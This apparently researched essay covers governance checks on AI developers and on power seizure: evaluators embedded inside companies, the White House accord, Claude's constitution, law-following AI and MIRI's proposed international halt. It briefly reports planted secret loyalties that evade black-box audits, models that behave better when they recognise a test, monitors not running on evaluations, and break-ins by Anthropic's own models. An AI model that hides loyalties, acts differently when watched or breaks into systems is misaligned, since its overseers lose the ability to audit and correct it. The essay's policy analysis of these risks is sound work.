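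Davidson and colleagues also want developers to publish rules for how their models behave, including a rule against helping anyone to seize power. Customers and researchers can then compare a model's behaviour with the rules and complain if it breaks them. This gives outsiders some power over retraining, though only for models they can use. A company could apply its published rules to every model it sells and keep an unrestricted version in-house, so the rules would do little to prevent a coup unless they cover internal models and somebody checks those too.

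Checks for hidden loyalties are the least developed of these safeguards. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could only question a model from outside mostly failed to find loyalties that researchers had planted for the test, while monitoring the training data was much more reliable. This is a reason to prefer auditors who work inside the company during training over those who receive the finished model.

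Another proposal is to spread the most capable systems among several independent organisations, so that no small group is the only one to have them. For example, Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier. This makes it harder for one company to sabotage an army, but it does not constrain a president who commands the army and can give every supplier's model the same order.

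### The same danger in a president's hands

Rozenshtein (2025) worries about such a president in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture at the University of Toledo. An abstract of his argument from the Law and Technology Workshop (2025) lists five ways AI could concentrate power in the executive branch. In the first, Congress or the courts accept broad emergency powers for the President to deal with AI crises. AI could also let the government enforce laws automatically and almost perfectly, dominate public debate with propaganda, and outpace the people who oversee national security.

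The remaining mechanism bears most directly on dismissal. DiNapoli (2026), replying to Rozenshtein, describes it as the possibility that a president gains the full control over the executive branch that some lawyers say the Constitution gives him. He quotes Rozenshtein's claim that the real limit on presidents "has always been practical, not constitutional". Even after replacing an official who refuses an order, a president needs thousands of employees to do the work, and some of them will delay, object or talk to journalists. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect AI to "come for the federal workforce" eventually, under this administration or another. If obedient models did most of these employees' work, *Trump v. Slaughter* would give a president far more control over the executive branch than it does today.

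A president would still need a company to supply the models and engineers to retrain them. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even under threat, but the Pentagon had other suppliers. Courts could still block what the models did, but only if somebody told them about it.

Rozenshtein's worry is also a reason to be careful about H.R. 9917, whose emergency clause might cover retraining. Congress could instead let officials order a stop or a return to an earlier version but forbid them to prescribe new training. To get the order lifted, the company could offer to retrain the model, much as Anthropic offered a new classifier in June. But retraining is sometimes the least disruptive repair, and a company might refuse to offer it.

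### Evaluators who work inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during training. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Under this arrangement the company would still make every decision about its models, but the evaluators would also know what it decided and why.

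The case for embedding evaluators rests largely on the summer's break-ins. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to test a model shortly before its public release, which could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face because the trouble began much earlier. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Apollo has an interest in the idea, since it is an evaluator and later became one of OpenAI's assessors. But OpenAI has admitted that its monitors were not running on the evaluations, which supports Apollo's point about procedures.

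Anthropic put the pledge into practice on 15 October with three levels of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms.

| Level | What the evaluators see | What they may publish | Evaluator in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What they need for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, on biological and chemical weapons |
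| Second | More information | Their findings without approval, after limited redactions | None named |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | The same as at the second level | METR |

METR has six people at Anthropic, with company computers and desks. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR can tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

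The company gave up its control over publication only after some bargaining. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report. Both companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One proposal was for the company's employees to watch the evaluators at work, which would presumably make other employees less willing to confide in the evaluators. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

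Trade secrets make disclosure difficult because a detail that helps the public judge a risk can also help a competitor. METR's right to dispute a redaction is a sensible compromise because it lets outsiders see that there is a disagreement, although they have to guess what it is about.

### Who can dismiss an evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. CNA and Infobae mention no fixed term for METR and no limit on Anthropic's right to end the arrangement, so the company can probably dismiss METR if it dislikes the findings. Doing so would bring bad publicity, and METR could still publish what it already knew. A smaller evaluator at the first level, which needs approval to publish, would have less leverage over the company.

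Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors that some regulators place inside large banks. But a bank supervisor works for a public authority that the bank cannot dismiss and that can order the bank to change its conduct. METR's staff work for a nonprofit that is at Anthropic by invitation, and no regulator acts on their reports.

Paying evaluators raises a similar problem. In Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks who will fund their work. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations call for evaluators to have full editorial control and to take no payment that depends on their findings. They also say AI companies should not own or govern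 evaluators, or do other significant business with them. Anthropic's first choice, Faculty, may fail that last condition because it belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell Claude to large businesses.

The evaluators also depend on employees, whom the company can dismiss much more easily. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and no one can tell who is right without the messages. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, the dismissals will have reduced what evaluators learn, whatever the reason for them. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews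 with staff, which would help only if developers could not punish them for what they said.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, METR and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so the access may still grow.

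None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a model. Evaluators depend on others to act on their findings, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions. An evaluator who saw a dangerous training run could warn management and then write a report, but the run might be over before anyone read the report.

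The companies could fix part of this without giving evaluators a veto. They could let evaluators report an urgent danger directly to the people who can order a stop, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or the directors whom Anthropic's trust elects. They could also promise to pause the activity for two or three days after such a warning, to give the committee or directors time to decide. Frequent false alarms would cost the company money, so it might need to limit the number of pauses each year. A fixed contract that only the committee or directors could end would keep management from dismissing the evaluator in the meantime.

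### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Axios summarised its message to the companies as "police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

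The companies agreed to four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and ensure that they do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" will check it again. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the other three layers and "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

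On paper, the committee is the most powerful of the four, because remedying a problem could include withdrawing a model. But the accord does not expressly authorize it to order a halt, and its independence depends on who controls the board. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the votes through special shares and can vote out any director. A committee there could be independent of Meta's managers in the ordinary sense and still have to consider his wishes.

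The auditor is weaker still because, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company that receives a harsh report can therefore look for a gentler auditor the following year. Accounting had the same problem, and after the Enron scandal Congress required listed companies to have independent directors, rather than managers, hire and dismiss the firm that audits their accounts. The AI companies could adopt that rule voluntarily, since the accord already asks them to create a suitable committee. California's plan to license auditors would add a public body that could punish lax ones.

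Nobody can enforce the accord in court. It still has some value, because companies that had made no such promise before September have accepted outside checks in principle, and its text states that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) called for legislation covering embedded evaluators, risk assessment, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of AI development. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei intends these as a minimum and opposes a broad ban on state laws. A law would change who can remove the people who decide, provided it also took the choice of evaluator away from the company.

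### Giving the model its own instructions

People can fail to notice a wrongful order or be too afraid to refuse it. Anthropic has tried to make Claude itself a further check. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training that describes the character and priorities it wants the model to have.

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to give very high priority to human oversight while people still lack good ways to tell whether an AI's values are sound. Claude may voice disagreement with a correction and, as a conscientious objector, decline to take part in something it finds wrong. But it should not lie, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere or otherwise resist when its legitimate overseers want to pause, retrain or shut it down. If those overseers disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Anthropic says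 this is because current law and custom make it responsible for Claude, not because it claims special wisdom.

This obedience has two exceptions. Claude should refuse to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If Claude has strong evidence that somebody has stolen its weights, or that an employee is training it without authorisation, it should stop helping and become passive, but it still should not fight retraining or shutdown.

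Under that last rule, a stolen model would let the thief retrain it. Anthropic accepts this weaker defence against thieves because Claude might be wrong about the theft. A model that goes passive by mistake fails in roughly the way a switched-off model does, and its developer can restore it, but one that mistakes its developer for a criminal and resists could be impossible to correct. This choice seems right as long as nobody can verify a model's judgement.

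In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when instructed to. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and does whatever the user can get away with. They are especially concerned about government, because human soldiers and civil servants have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders, and replacing them with AI henchmen would remove that check. They therefore want the law to require that AI agents be law-following before the government uses them in sensitive work.

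The two approaches protect against different abuses. A law-following model would refuse to help an official who orders illegal surveillance, but it might help with surveillance that the law does not yet prohibit, which was Amodei's worry in the Pentagon dispute. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks the model to consider whether power is being gained by a fair process, remains subject to courts and elections, and is exercised openly. These questions cover more than the law does, but they leave more to the judgement of a model whose values a private company chose.

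Both approaches need somebody to say who has legitimate authority. Suppose four of Anthropic's directors vote to withdraw Claude and Amodei tells the engineers to keep it running. Company law would favour the directors. But Claude receives only the text it is given and cannot check with the board, so whoever controls that text can present either order as official. Anthropic tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from the company, which helps against an outsider but not against an employee with the right access. Cryptographic signatures could show that several named people had approved an order, but not that they still held their jobs or had signed freely, unless a body outside the company kept the list of authorised signatories.

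The law is often unclear. In mid-September 2026, for example, a law-following model asked to remove Claude from a Pentagon contractor's systems would have had to work out which of Anthropic's two supply-chain designations was still in force. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty but leave open much of how an agent should deal with it. If an agent in a federal agency followed the executive branch's reading of the law, the President's lawyers would decide what it refused.

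The more basic way to defeat this design is to retrain the model, because Claude's willingness to refuse an illegitimate order is stored in its weights and anyone who can change the weights can remove it. A developer can train a model that obeys the order, and a customer can buy a different model. Instructions to a model therefore help most against people who can use it but cannot alter it. They must be combined with the signatures and outside checks described above to work against the developer's own leaders.

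Training may also fail to produce the behaviour its developer wants. In an essay that Lockwood quotes, Amodei said a feasible goal for 2026 was for Claude to "almost never" go against the spirit of its constitution. That is a modest aim for a safeguard against a coup, where one failure could be enough. The break-ins by Anthropic's own models also happened in 2026. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models. The company acknowledges that specialised models may not fully fit it, so the public cannot assume that Claude Gov would refuse the same orders.

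### A halt that several governments control

MIRI believes that none of this would be enough, because it expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like present methods. In 2025, its researchers proposed that governments prepare the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development and use across many countries, so that this "off switch" is ready before anyone decides to use it.

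Each government would order the data centres on its own territory to shut down, and their operators would carry out the order, so a halt would work only if every country with enough chips took part. If the governments had agreed to act only together, any one of them could veto a halt. If each had instead promised to halt whenever another gave a warning, a government could use a false alarm to hold back a competitor. The second rule is safer if failing to halt is more dangerous than halting unnecessarily, but it is hard to imagine a major power accepting it.

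*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from MIRI that starts with a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs and some research, while people could keep using existing models that were safe. This avoids part of the problem, because nobody would have to recognise an emergency in time and persuade the others to stop. Members would have to agree before the banned work could resume.

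The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². By outside estimates, training GPT-4 in 2022 took about 2 × 10²⁵, twenty times the proposed limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. At about 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s perform some 6.4 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second. They would take about 18 days to reach the monitored level and five years to reach the ban, so anyone trying to break the ban sooner would have to hide far more chips.

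Verification would start with the chips. Few companies make the most advanced ones, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and track them from the factory. It is harder to check whether a declared data centre is training a new model or only running an old one, because the owner will not want foreigners to see its data and code. Research is the hardest to verify. Someone who finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing could make the limits ten times too high without any extra chips. Scher and colleagues would ban such research and rely on several kinds of monitoring, but they accept that technical progress could make the agreement less effective and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

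Any of the leading governments could also defeat the treaty by leaving. American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, so a president acting alone could probably end the halt on the American side. Other countries could respond with sanctions or threats, which might deter a small state but would be a dangerous way to restrain the United States or China.

The inspectors would also need protection from dismissal. In 2002, after a campaign by the United States, the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, about three years before his term ended. An international tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but by then the organisation had a new director-general.

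Amodei rejects a halt of this kind, arguing that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the technology will bring great benefits. He proposes a much looser arrangement in which democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they could verify compliance, and the United States would keep its controls on chip exports to China. MIRI can answer that a treaty with China would bind both sides, so neither would build powerful AI first. But that answer holds only if verification works, because a side that complied would fall behind one that cheated undetected. Amodei runs a company that would lose a great deal of money in a halt, though that does not make his worry about cheating less reasonable.

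The United States and China have so far taken only small steps. In September 2026 the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Either side could use it to ask the other to stop a model, but it gives neither side a way to check that the model has stopped.
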